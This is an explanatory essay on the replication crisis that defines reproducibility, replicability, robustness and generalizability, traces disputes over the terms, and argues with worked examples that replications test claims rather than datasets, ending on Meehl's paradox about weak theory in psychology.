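# The replication crisis and the theory crisis: reproducibility, replicability, and whether claims or datasets should replicate

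## What reproducibility, replicability and generalizability mean

The replication crisis refers to the discovery, over the past two decades, that many published scientific findings do not recur when other researchers test them. In 2005 the medical researcher John Ioannidis published an essay titled "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False". In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large team, retested published psychology studies and reported that fewer than half had replicated. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) found statistically significant results matching the original pattern for 151 of the 274 claims they tested.

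Researchers disagree about the cause of the replication crisis. Many blame poor methods, such as small samples and selective reporting. Others blame weak theory, because a vague theory doesn't specify exactly what a finding means or under what conditions it should recur. The dispute is hard to follow without consistent terms for the different ways of checking a result, and for decades scientists used "reproducibility" and "replicability" in contradictory ways.

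In 2017 the US Congress directed the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, to commission a study of reproducibility and replicability. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private nonprofit institutions that advise the US government, carried out the study. Their committee of 15 experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, published its findings in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The committee meant its definitions to apply to every field.

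The National Academies define reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means "obtaining consistent results across studies aimed at ...", where each study has collected its own data. Generalizability is the extent to which results apply in contexts or populations that differ from the original.

Given the data, the code and a full description, rerunning an analysis should in many cases reproduce exactly the same numbers. This doesn't prove that the result is correct, because a mistake in the code gives the same wrong answer on every run. A new study that tries to replicate the result will not return exactly the same numbers, and the National Academies stress that even rigorous, correctly analysed and openly reported work may fail to replicate.

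### Four checks on one study

These three terms leave out a fourth check, robustness. Two competent analysts can make different but reasonable decisions about the same dataset and reach different conclusions, and a finding is robust if it survives such differences. The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit, took part in SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a large programme that tested published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. The Center's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) sets out SCORE's vocabulary and defines robustness as investigating the same question with the same data and "justifiable alternative analyses". The word "justifiable" rules out an analysis that somebody picked for the answer it gives.

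Nosek and colleagues (2025), in *A Brief Glossary of Terms about Repeatability*, added "repeatability" as an umbrella term for reproducibility, robustness and replicability. The term does not cover generalizability or truth. The Center says that a credible finding is worth taking seriously but may still be false.

| Check | Data | Analysis | What a failure may point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Same | Same | Mistakes or gaps in the files, the code or the write-up |
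| Robustness | Same | Different but justifiable | A result that hangs on one analyst's choices |
| Replicability | New, for the same question | Usually the same or similar | Chance, bias, or an unnoticed difference between the studies |
| Generalizability | New, from another population or setting | Same or different | A limit to where the finding holds |

Suppose a team wants to know whether a short walk helps people do arithmetic. It randomly assigns half of a group of 120 students at one university to walk for ten minutes and the other half to sit, then gives them all a 40-question test. The walkers average 26 marks and the sitters 24. In each group the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the marks spread around the average, is 5.

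To check reproducibility, a colleague runs the team's script on the team's data and should get 26 and 24 again. If the script returns 25 and 24, the team either misreported its result or shared the wrong files. To check robustness, the colleague keeps the data but adjusts for the students' earlier maths grades, or compares medians because a few students scored close to zero. If the two-mark advantage shrinks to half a mark, the finding depended heavily on one way of analysing the data.

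To test replicability, another team recruits new students at a similar university, gives them the same walk and the same test, and looks for a similar gap. A study of generalizability would test twelve-year-olds or retired people instead. If the walk has no effect on them, the original finding may still be right about students. The distinction between these two checks is not sharp, since students at another university are already a slightly different population, and the committee counts a new study in a new laboratory or context as an attempt at replication.

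### The statistical terms

The effect size is the magnitude of the effect, which in the walking study is two marks, or 0.4 when divided by the standard deviation of 5. Researchers often divide by the standard deviation so that they can compare studies with different scales. The null hypothesis is that walking makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, and here it is about 0.03. Researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is at or below the significance threshold, which is most often 0.05. A false positive is a study that rejects the null hypothesis when it is true.

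Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. If walking adds two marks, a study with 60 students in each group will reach significance a little under six times in ten. An exact copy of the study would therefore miss the effect about four times in ten, even if both studies were done correctly. Raising the power to 90 percent would require a little over 130 students in each group.

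The committee's original text wrongly described the p-value as the likelihood of getting the observed difference by chance. Mayo (2019), in *National Academies of Science*, objected that any exact result is improbable in some respect, so a researcher who took such improbability as evidence would find effects almost everywhere. For example, a fair coin has only about a 2.5 percent chance of landing heads exactly 500 times in 1,000 tosses, even though that is the result most consistent with a fair coin. The correct p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, which for 500 heads is 1. The National Academies amended the text accordingly in December 2019. They also warn against the common mistake of reading a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

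Publication bias is the preference of researchers and journals for statistically significant, positive results, which leaves other results unpublished. Questionable research practices are undisclosed choices in collecting, analysing or reporting data that make a positive result more likely. For example, a researcher might stop recruiting participants as soon as p falls to 0.05, or test twenty relationships and report only the one that was statistically significant.

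The National Academies illustrate the danger with a large trial of aspirin for heart attack patients in the late 1980s. The journal asked the researchers to identify which subgroups benefited more or less. Richard Peto, one of the researchers, thought this would produce spurious patterns, and when he gave in he added a subgroup analysis by astrological sign. It found that aspirin helped Capricorns most and did not help Geminis or Libras.

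### What the committee concluded

The committee declined to give a single figure for the extent of the problem. The replication projects it reviewed reported success rates from under 20% to over 75%, but they used different criteria and did not choose studies at random. Several systematic efforts to reproduce published computations failed in more than half of their attempts, mostly because of insufficient detail about data, code and workflow.

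The National Academies also rejected the overall rate of failure as a measure of the health of science, because some failures are useful. They class a source of non-replicability as potentially helpful when it comes from studying a complicated system with imperfect knowledge. One of their examples is the development of aluminium-lithium alloys for aircraft. The first generation was simple and behaved consistently. The second contained more lithium and failed in manufacturing because engineers did not yet understand how the elements interacted. Learning how they did led to a third generation that was more complex and more reliable. Unhelpful sources include publication bias, careless design, errors, incomplete reporting and, rarely, fraud. Career incentives contribute to several of these.

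The distinction is sound, but it is hard to use when a replication fails, because the failure alone doesn't show which kind of source produced it. The National Academies concede that finding out takes time and money. Until somebody does that work, the original authors can always suggest that the failure came from a helpful source.

The committee also advises against judging replications as pass or fail, especially by the rule that a replication succeeds only if both studies reach statistical significance. Under that rule, a new result with p = 0.051 fails to replicate an original result with p = 0.049, although the two are practically the same. The committee recommends that researchers first specify which feature of the result interests them, such as its direction or magnitude, and then assess how close the two results are, given the uncertainty of each. This gives a degree of replication,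 with a middle range where the evidence is indeterminate.

This matters in the walking study. Suppose a replication with another 120 students finds an advantage of 1.2 marks, with a p-value of about 0.19. It fails by the significance rule. But the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.2 to 3.8 marks in the original and from about −0.6 to 3.0 in the replication. The two results are quite compatible, and both are so imprecise that "indeterminate" is probably the fair verdict. However, Mayo points out that the committee never showed that comparing distributions is more reliable than a threshold fixed in advance when false positives count as well as missed effects, and that it left vague how similar two distributions have to be.

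Third, the National Academies consider a heavy emphasis on retesting single studies an inefficient way to gain dependable knowledge, and they prefer reviews of all the evidence on a question. Their best example is tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug. Of 23 clinical trials, 22 did not reach significance at the 0.05 level, yet when reviewers pooled the trials, they found that the drug cut the odds of death by 16 percent. Anyone who judged the trials one at a time would have dismissed a drug that works. The National Academies' press release, *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), likewise advises the public not to base a serious decision on one study, and not to let one contrary study overturn a conclusion supported by many lines of evidence.

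The committee recognized, however, that if journals have rejected negative results, a review that pools the published papers will be biased too. Reviewers can search for unpublished studies, but estimates of the share of medical reviews that include them range from 6 to 50 percent.

### Why the words are confused

*Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces the phrase "reproducible research" to the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout, whose group turned seismic recordings into images of underground rock. From at least 1990, Claerbout required his doctoral students to set up their theses so that a colleague could rebuild the analysis and every figure with a single command. He and a co-author wrote in 1992 that judging reproducibility then took no expert, since "a clerk can do it". Claerbout's group didn't need a word for collecting new data, but epidemiologists did, and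 in 2006 Roger Peng and colleagues reserved "replication" for studies by independent investigators with independent data. The National Academies' definitions follow this usage.

Other people used the words the other way round. In a 2009 paper at a machine learning workshop, Drummond used "replicability" for what Claerbout had called reproducibility. Barba notes that he gave little justification beyond finding it reasonable. Some writers in microbiology and immunology also swapped the terms. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) introduced badges for papers whose results others had confirmed. It too used "replicability" when a different team worked with the original authors' materials, and "reproducibility" when a different team built everything afresh.

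Whether this was a blunder depends on where one starts. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, thinks that it was Claerbout who broke with established usage. In analytical chemistry, repeatability is the agreement between measurements that one analyst makes in quick succession with the same equipment, and reproducibility is the agreement between laboratories. A textbook formula connects them:

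s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation within a laboratory, s_L² is the variance due to differences between laboratories, and s_R is the reproducibility standard deviation. If s_r is 3 units and s_L is 4, s_R is 5. Reproducibility in this sense always involves fresh measurements. Barba answers that the international vocabulary of measurement, on which ACM relied, does not define "replicability". Also, someone who reruns a colleague's code changes the operator, place and time, which meets that vocabulary's definition of reproducibility conditions. Her argument removes ACM's stated ground for the swap, though it does not make Claerbout's usage older than the chemists'.

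In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM explained that it was swapping its definitions of reproducibility and replicability to match the wider research community, after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization. It did not change the old badges, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means that another team got the result with the original authors' materials, while one from 2021 means that another team got it with its own materials. ACM's new definition of replicability still differs from the National Academies' definition, because for a computational experiment it requires independently written software but not necessarily new data.

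Usage is still inconsistent elsewhere. Political scientists and economists tend to use "replication" for all of these concepts, and they call the files that let a reader rerun an analysis "replication files". In biomedical laboratories, "replicates" are often parallel runs of one test on one sample, according to a commenter on Language Log's *Replicate vs. reproduce (or vice versa?)*, a post about Barba's survey. The guide from the NNLM, the US network of medical libraries, still treats reproducibility, replicability and repeatability as roughly the same thing.

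The Center for Open Science admits that it contributed to the confusion. Its well-known "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data, so they tested replicability. Its new umbrella term, "repeatability", could also cause confusion because chemists already use it in a much narrower sense.

### The same question or similar methods

The National Academies are inconsistent about whether a replication must use the same methods as the original study. Their formal definition of replicability requires the studies to aim at "the same scientific question" but doesn't mention methods. In the chapter that explains the definition, they let the second study use "the same or different methods". Yet in the executive summary they shorten replicability to "new data collection and similar methods", and in the chapter on judging replications they describe an attempt at replication as applying "the same methods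 to the same scientific question".

A faithful copy of the walking study is a replication whether replication requires similar methods or only the same question. But suppose another team has students cycle for ten minutes and then take a memory test, and the cyclists do no better than the sitters. If replication requires similar methods, this is a different study, and its result doesn't count against the original finding. If replication requires only the same question, the answer depends on how the question is phrased. The cycling study is a replication, and its result counts against the original, if the question is whether light exercise sharpens thinking, but not if the question is whether a ten-minute walk raises arithmetic marks.

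A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible, and a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure. To determine which of the two ideas the walking study tested, we have to look at what the original team claimed, because the data, an average of 26 against an average of 24, fit both ideas equally well.

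## Why a replication tests a claim and not a dataset

Nobody expects a second walking study to return averages of exactly 26 and 24. If anything should recur, it is the claim that the team made about the world on the strength of those averages. The argument for this has five steps:

1. A scientific claim covers more cases than the researchers observed.
2. Rerunning the analysis on the original data checks only the computation.
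3. New data can test the claim, but no new study matches the original in every respect, so somebody has to judge which differences matter.
4. That judgement depends on a theory, however rough, of what produces the result.
5. What should recur, then, is the claim, in the conditions where the theory leads us to expect it.

Most of the controversy is about how to judge differences, because researchers in much of psychology have no shared theory for doing so.

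### Data and phenomena

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, point out that every study takes place in a particular climate and at a particular point in history, with one sample and one way of measuring. Those exact conditions will never recur, so researchers who limited their conclusions to them would only be describing a past event. Anyone who claims to have found a regularity is therefore making a claim about situations that nobody has observed.

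The philosophers Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, distinguish data from phenomena. Data are records, such as thermometer readings. Phenomena are the facts about the world that researchers infer from data, such as the melting point of lead. An experimenter measuring that melting point takes many readings, which differ slightly even when the equipment works well, and averages them. The resulting estimate might be 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees Celsius, even if no single reading was exactly 327.5. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees, but not why the fourth reading was a little higher than the fifth. That difference depended on the purity of the sample, the thermometer, when the observer looked, and much else.

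Recalculating the average from the same readings would catch an arithmetic mistake, but not a thermometer that reads two degrees too high, because the error is in every reading. A second laboratory with its own thermometer could catch that error. Its readings would be scattered differently, but that wouldn't count against the first laboratory as long as the two estimates of the melting point agreed.

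Bogen and Woodward also hold that theories generally explain phenomena and do not predict data. Votsis disagrees in *Making contact with observations*, arguing that a theory does entail data once we add suitable auxiliary assumptions about things like the instrument and the sample. The melting point of lead is one of his cases. Even if he is right, we shouldn't expect the same readings from one laboratory to the next, because the assumptions about the thermometer and the sample are different each time.

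### Broad claims from narrow evidence

Researchers often claim more than their statistics support. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (2017) opens with two possible titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title because they have little interest in the word "chair" itself, but it is a far larger claim.

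In *The generalizability crisis*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues that most statistical tests in psychology fail to support the verbal claims researchers attach to them, because the words and the statistics refer to different sets of possible observations. The technical issue is the use of random effects, which model the observed cases as a sample from a larger population and so allow for how much the unobserved cases might differ. The published version of *The generalizability crisis* notes that psychologists routinely model participants this way, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, though they clearly mean to generalize over those too.

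A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that nouns and verbs in general produce the same average response in some brain region, but that individual words differ, with a standard deviation of 10 units within each category. A team picks three nouns and three verbs. Just from the choice of words, the gap between the two sets will vary with a standard deviation of

√(10²/3 + 10²/3) ≈ 8.2 units.

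The team scans 100 people, and the standard error due to differences between people is 2 units. If the team's test accounts only for differences between people, it will treat any gap between nouns and verbs larger than about 3.9 units as significant. Gaps that large will occur about 64 percent of the time, although the test's false positive rate is supposed to be 5 percent. Scanning 1,000 people raises the rate to about 88 percent, because the standard error falls to about 0.6 units while the gap due to the words stays the same.

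If a second team scans new people with the same six words, it will usually find the same gap, because the gap is real for those words. This is a successful replication if replication means repeating the procedure, even though the claim about nouns and verbs is false. Showing that the claim is false requires different words. Using more words also helps, as long as the statistical model treats them as a sample. With 50 nouns and 50 verbs, the uncertainty due to the choice of words falls from 8.2 units to 2.

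The psychologist Daniël Lakens objected to Yarkoni's argument in a review. Yarkoni's examples include the claim that cleanliness makes moral judgements less severe, which a researcher might draw from one group of people who read one set of words and rated one set of stories. Lakens replied that psychologists reason deductively, stating a hypothesis beforehand, deriving a prediction and testing it, rather than generalizing from data like this.

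Yarkoni, in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, answers that a confirmed prediction does not deductively establish a theory. "If the theory is true, we will see a difference; we see a difference; so the theory is true" is a fallacy, because something else could have caused the difference. The inference becomes reasonable only with the added premise that the difference would be unlikely if the theory were false. This seems right, and the six words are an example of why the premise matters. With 100 participants, the difference appears 64 percent of the time when the claim is false, so the premise fails whether the team wrote down its hypothesis before or after the scans.

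### What makes a study a replication

Nosek and Errington, of the Center for Open Science, argue that replication is usually defined incorrectly, as repeating a study's procedure and seeing whether the result recurs. They call this definition intuitive and easy to apply. Suppose a team wants to replicate an American study, run in English, with Tagalog speakers in the Philippines. Translating the materials would change the procedure, but the participants might not understand the English originals. The usual definition would also rule out replication in large parts of science, because nobody can repeat an earthquake, a supernova or an election.

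Nosek and Errington instead define a replication as a study for which researchers would regard any outcome as "diagnostic evidence" about an earlier claim. An outcome consistent with the claim has to increase confidence in it, and an inconsistent outcome has to decrease that confidence. The two changes needn't be equally large, since they depend on the existing evidence.

A study that meets only the first condition tests generalizability. If twelve-year-olds did better after a walk, the walking team would say that the effect is broader than they thought, but if the children did no better, the team could still believe in the effect for adults. Similarly, the cycling study with the memory test replicates the walking study only if a failure would make anybody doubt the original claim.

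Every replication is also a test of generalizability, because its conditions always differ somewhat from the original ones, but not every test of generalizability is a replication. While a theory is immature, there are many conditions in which researchers don't yet know whether a claim holds, and failures there don't discredit it. As they learn where the effect occurs, they can commit to more predictions, and more of their new studies count as replications. With a complete theory, every test of generalizability would be a replication. If the claim keeps failing, researchers have to restrict it to narrower conditions until it no longer predicts anything.

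Nosek and Errington's best example is the work of Otto Loewi, who shared the 1936 Nobel Prize in medicine. Loewi showed that a frog's vagus nerve releases a substance, later identified as acetylcholine, that inhibits the heart. This suggested that nerves send signals chemically. But other researchers, and Loewi himself, later failed to replicate the result. Eventually somebody realized that the time of year mattered. Loewi had first used winter frogs, and the failed attempts used summer frogs, whose hearts respond to acetylcholine in a way that makes the effect much harder to demonstrate. Once researchers understood the role of the season, they stopped counting the summer experiments as replications.

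The seasonal explanation made a new prediction that later experiments supported. That distinguishes it from an excuse for a failed replication, which it otherwise closely resembles.

### Direct and conceptual replication

Psychologists have argued for years about whether direct or conceptual replications are more valuable. In *The Alleged Crisis and the Illusion of Exact Replication*, Stroebe and Strack (2014) argue that copying a procedure is not enough, because the same procedure may test something different at another time or in another population. They want replicators to make sure the new conditions reflect the theoretical variable the original researchers manipulated or measured.

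Critics have raised this worry about Many Labs, a series of projects in which many laboratories replicate the same psychology studies. In *The role of replication studies in theory building*, the philosopher Irvine (2021) recounts that critics asked whether the associations of national symbols had changed, whether the laboratories were too warm or too cold, and whether people still see frequent work travel as a neutral fact about a parent. Irvine agrees with Stroebe and Strack that all replications in psychology are conceptual to some degree.

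The psychologists Crandall and Sherman argue that conceptual replications contribute more to theory, and that direct ones increase confidence only modestly. Zwaan and colleagues defend direct replication, arguing that a failure can show that the evidence doesn't support an effect that a theory predicts, or can prompt researchers to find out what went wrong. Irvine objects that this works only if we already trust the measurements. Zwaan and colleagues suggest that we can trust a published procedure to some extent because authors, reviewers and editors have endorsed it, but that offers little reassurance when the field is worried about what its journals publish.

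Nosek and Errington consider the distinction irrelevant at best. They say researchers copy the original procedure because they don't know which parts of it matter. Until they know, copying reduces the number of unknown differences between the studies.

Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions?*, say that whether and how to replicate a study depends on the aim. A phenomenon worth explaining has to be stable, which direct replications can show, and general, which requires conceptual replications. If the aim is to test a theory, they think testing another of its predictions is often more informative than repeating the first study in any form.

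Neither reusing the same words nor choosing new ones is better in general, so the dispute is easier to settle when somebody states the claim. Scanning new people with the same six words is a good test of the claim that the brain region responds differently to those words, but a poor test of the claim about nouns and verbs, which requires new words.

### Do infants understand false beliefs?

A replication is much harder to judge when researchers disagree about the claim it tests. In *Growth From Uncertainty* (2023), the philosopher Jane Lavelle describes such a dispute about infants. In a classic experiment from 1983, a child watches a puppet, Maxi, put his chocolate in one cupboard and leave. His mother then moves it to another. When the experimenter asks where Maxi will look, most three-year-olds name the cupboard where the chocolate is. From about age four, children name the one where Maxi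 left it. Researchers have repeated this result hundreds of times, and for decades most concluded that younger children cannot attribute false beliefs to other people.

In 2005 Onishi and Baillargeon challenged this with a test that required no speech. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, and 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched for a toy in a place that didn't match that person's belief about where it was. In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra tested two-year-olds with a different method, based on the idea that children look towards where they expect somebody to act. The children watched a video in which a puppet hid a ball in one of two boxes while a woman looked on. She then turned away, and the puppet took the ball out of the scene. When she turned back, a chime sounded, and the researchers recorded whether the child looked first at the window above the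 box where she should think the ball was. In one version 9 of 10 children did, and in the other 8 of 10. The team had excluded another 11 children who didn't look at the right place in the practice trials.

Other researchers were much less successful with the same videos. Dörrenberg and colleagues tested 66 two-year-olds and got the expected pattern in only one of the two versions. Schuwerk and colleagues had to exclude 28 of 48 children after the practice trials, and only 7 of the remaining 20 looked first at the correct window. In 2018 Kulke and Rakoczy collected published and unpublished attempts, and 5 of the 20 researchers who answered had replicated the result.

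Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate replied that these failures did not cast doubt on early belief understanding, since more than 30 published reports using 11 different methods supported it. Sceptics answered that nobody yet knew whether infants attribute false beliefs. The same disagreement arose over the looking-time method. Baillargeon suggested that others had failed because they carried it out slightly differently, while Rubio-Fernández worried that researchers were adjusting the method until it gave the answer they wanted. Either could be right, because adjusting a method until it detects an ability makes sense if infants have that ability but produces misleading evidence if they don't.

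In *When a Crisis Becomes an Opportunity*, Lavelle (2022) argues that researchers disagree over which experiments are replications because they have no agreed theory of the concepts or of the methods. She therefore doubts that more replication will resolve the problem.

The narrowest of three possible claims is that these particular videos make two-year-olds look at the correct window. A broader claim is that infants expect people to act in line with what those people want, know or believe. Lavelle calls this the anticipation phenomenon, and it leaves open why infants have the expectation. The broadest claim is that infants attribute beliefs to others. Some researchers accept the phenomenon but think infants only track patterns of behaviour, or attribute something simpler than a belief.

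The failed replications are strong evidence against the narrowest claim but provide little evidence about the broadest one, because a child who doesn't look at the right window may have no expectation, or may have one that the method fails to detect. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) similarly concludes that the method doesn't reliably make children predict actions and so cannot test their understanding of false beliefs. The results don't show whether infants have this understanding, but they remove an important piece of the evidence for it.

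Many Babies 2, a collaboration of many laboratories, began with the premise, accepted by both sides, that infants expect others to pursue goals. Its researchers made a cartoon in which a bear chases a mouse through a forked tunnel. In a pilot, 68 percent of 65 toddlers looked towards the exit where the bear would go. The researchers could then change only whether the bear sees which way the mouse went. If toddlers don't respond to that change, the researchers will find it harder to blame the cartoon.

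### Objections

Infant research also illustrates the most obvious objection to all this. If what should recur is a claim, and the claim is vague, its defenders can explain away any failure. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, set out the logic. Researchers derive a prediction from a theory T together with auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ:

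T and A₁ and A₂ … and Aₙ → O

If they don't observe O, T or at least one of the assumptions is false, and they can't tell which by logic alone. Sometimes it is right to blame an assumption. When the planets didn't move as Newton predicted, he suggested that unknown bodies were disturbing them, and Earp and Trafimow count this as a correct defence of his theory.

Nosek and Errington answer that researchers should commit themselves before they see the results. They admit that this is not always possible, since the outcome may already be known or the equipment may turn out to have malfunctioned. Davis-Stober and colleagues add that preregistration, which means recording hypotheses and analysis plans before seeing the data, makes the auxiliary assumptions explicit, but any that were arbitrary remain so.

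Earp and Trafimow offer a way to calculate how much a failed replication should lower confidence in a finding. Suppose an admirer of the original researcher believes that a finding is 50 times as likely to be true as false. After a failed replication, the admirer should multiply these odds by the probability of such a failure if the finding is true, divided by its probability if the finding is false. If that ratio is 0.5, the odds fall to 25. A second, less convincing failure with a ratio of 0.8 lowers them to 20. In their example, ten failures with ratios between 0.5 and 0.8 lower the odds to 0.54, so even the admirer should think the finding more likely false than true.

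The method depends on accurate ratios. If ten laboratories all made the same mistake, their results are closer to one failure than to ten, and multiplying the ratios exaggerates the evidence. A committed supporter of the claim can also insist that a failure was equally likely whether the claim was true or false, which makes the ratio 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. But anyone who says this is denying that the study was a replication in Nosek and Errington's sense, and other people can ask why the supporter didn't say so beforehand.

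Critics also complain that conceptual replications tend to count only when they succeed. Doyen and colleagues, whom Earp and Trafimow quote, wrote that "there is no such thing as a 'conceptual failure to replicate.'" If a study with a new method finds the effect, researchers publish it as support, but if it doesn't, they blame the method and leave the study unpublished. After a few years the literature contains many successes using different methods, which look like strong evidence even if the effect doesn't exist.

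Nosek and Errington agree, and their definition excludes such studies, because a study that couldn't have lowered anyone's confidence in a claim is not a replication. Few studies with new methods therefore qualify, and they regard replicating a claim by a different method as a milestone for a field. But relabeling the excluded studies doesn't get the failed ones published. For that, journals have to publish studies whatever the result, for instance by accepting them on the basis of the plan.

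Irvine worries that good replications may be impossible for now in some areas of psychology, because they are hardest to do where theory is weakest. She calls a replication good if it seems to test the core claim of the original study and is hard to dismiss. To do a good direct replication, researchers need to know how differences in culture, education or history affect people's responses to the materials. To do a good conceptual one, they also need to know what causes the phenomenon and what effects it has.

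Irvine thinks replications yield little for the effort they take. In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault compared mercury and air thermometers and found that air thermometers agreed with one another best. He did not conclude that they measured temperature correctly, because instruments can agree and all be wrong. Conceptual replications are supposed to do better, since it would be a strange coincidence if quite different methods gave the same wrong answer. But Irvine points out that the methods usually share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

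Agreement between two methods is more informative when researchers know the errors in each one in advance. One way to measure poverty is to count people below an income threshold. Another is to count people who can't afford their society's customary way of life. Experts believe the second method misses many older people. After allowing for that error, a researcher found that the two methods identified similar groups, which supports both.

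Nosek and Errington say almost the opposite, that replication may be most valuable where understanding is weakest. I think the two views are compatible once we specify which claim is being tested.

Regnault's repeated readings could not establish what air thermometers measured, but they gave him reason to prefer air to mercury before anyone had a good theory of heat. Similarly, a careful direct replication can eliminate a supposed effect before psychologists spend years theorizing about it. Irvine accepts that direct replications help rule out false positives.

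She would rather call most replications exploratory studies, and she takes the work of Luttrell, Petty and Xu as her model. After a Many Labs project failed to replicate a finding about persuasion, they identified differences between the original study and the replication that might explain the failure, and varied them in an experiment. Ebersole and colleagues then repeated that experiment at nine sites, where some of the new findings held up and others did not. Whether or not we call these studies exploratory, the researchers specified which differences should matter before testing them.

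In *Why Replication Is Overrated*, the philosopher Uljana Feest (2019) doubts that replication deserves its central place. Suppose children do better on an IQ test after listening to a fast piece by Mozart in a major key. The cause could be Mozart, the speed or the key, which Feest calls the problem of conceptual scope. A direct replication can rule out chance and give evidence of an effect, but it uses the same piece, so it can't show which feature is responsible. A conceptual replication with another piece by Mozart assumes that both pieces work through the same feature, which is the point in question.

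Feest supports this with the history of research on the Mozart effect, which Rauscher, Shaw and Ky reported in 1993. Newman and colleagues, and later Steele, failed to find it with other tests of spatial reasoning. Rauscher then conceded that the effect was limited to the kind of reasoning the original test measured. Chabris suggested that the music worked because it was upbeat and put people in a good mood. Feest says the two sides were mostly arguing about what kind of effect it was, and she considers this exploration rather than replication.

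Feest's argument counts against the view that copying a procedure is enough. It counts less against the view that replications test claims, since she too holds that any judgement of sameness relies on concepts. Newman's and Steele's experiments were replications in Nosek and Errington's sense, because their failure to replicate the effect made Rauscher give up a broad claim about spatial reasoning. Davis-Stober and colleagues also report that later work found a much smaller effect than the original, so there may be little to explore. Feest is right, however, that researchers would never have arrived at mood as the explanation by repetition alone.

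### Why data and code still matter

Even if the claim is what should recur, researchers still need to share their data and code so that others can find mistakes in the original analysis. Suppose the walking team's script swapped the labels of the two groups, so that the sitters really averaged 26. A colleague with the data and the script could find the mistake in an afternoon. Without them, another team could spend a year recruiting students to test a claim that never had any support, and when the replication failed, people would argue about the differences between the universities.

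Shared data also let other people check whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. A statistician needs each person's response to each word, not just the published averages, to find out how much the gap between nouns and verbs depends on the choice of words. Davis-Stober and colleagues call shared data and code indispensable for evaluating new models under alternative specifications.

Replicators also have to know what the original researchers did before they can judge which differences matter. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which set out to replicate laboratory studies of cancer, could not complete many of its replications, partly because most of the original papers described their methods in too little detail.

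Well-documented software takes a lot of time to write, and researchers who share it then have to maintain it and answer questions about it. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe a compromise in which journals require researchers to be open about what they did but don't require every result to be fully reproducible on publication. Other laboratories would then improve the code for the methods that prove useful. That may be reasonable for a new computational method, which people will soon try out, but it works less well for a psychology experiment that nobody may ever repeat, because others can then check only the data and the script.

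## What it means to say that theory is weak

Judging whether the frogs' season mattered required some theory of how nerves act on the heart. Psychologists have complained for about sixty years that their theories are too weak to support such judgements. By "weak", some critics mean that a theory predicts so little that it can hardly fail. Others mean that the steps from theory to experiment are so loose that a failed experiment proves nothing about the theory, or that researchers never said precisely what they were claiming.

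### Meehl's paradox

The first complaint comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), he noticed that better measurement makes a theory harder to confirm in physics but easier to confirm in psychology.

A physical theory typically predicts a number. As instruments improve, the range of readings compatible with that number narrows, so a false theory becomes more likely to fail. A psychological theory typically predicts only a direction, for example that walkers will do better than sitters. Researchers test it by trying to reject the null hypothesis of no difference. As their samples grow, they can detect smaller differences, and Meehl thought that some difference almost always exists. He and David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 high school seniors in Minnesota, covering 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religious preference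 and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91 percent of the pairs of variables.

Meehl then imagined a science with no understanding, in which somebody randomly draws a theory from an urn of all the field's theories and an experiment from an urn of all possible experiments. The theory has nothing to do with the experiment. But if there is always some difference, and the study is large enough to detect it, the difference will be in the predicted direction half the time. Meehl compared this to a weather theory that predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days of the month.

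A made-up example shows both halves of the paradox. Suppose the true effects in some field are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, on the scale where the walking effect was 0.4. A worthless theory's predictions are unrelated to the true effects. If the theory predicts a direction, it passes when the result is significant in that direction at the 0.05 level. If it predicts an effect of exactly 0.2, it passes when the result does not differ significantly from 0.2.

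| People in each group | Chance that a worthless directional prediction passes | Chance that a worthless prediction of exactly 0.2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 21% |
| 100,000 | 48% | 2% |

With 60 people in each group, the exact prediction is easier to pass because so many results are compatible with it. Predicting a number is demanding only when measurement is good. The paradox doesn't justify small samples either. A larger study gives a better answer to whether walkers do better, but it doesn't give much support to any particular theory of why. This point is easy to overlook. *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, is by a reader who had missed it, even though Meehl italicized it in his first paragraph.

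Meehl conceded that his argument is less convincing for experiments that assign people to groups at random. He still believed it because he thought almost any stimulus slightly affects arousal or attention. His examples included findings that people remember nonsense syllables better in a faint smell of peppermint and solve problems a little worse in a messy room. These examples are weak evidence today, because a replicator would want to check such small, surprising effects first.

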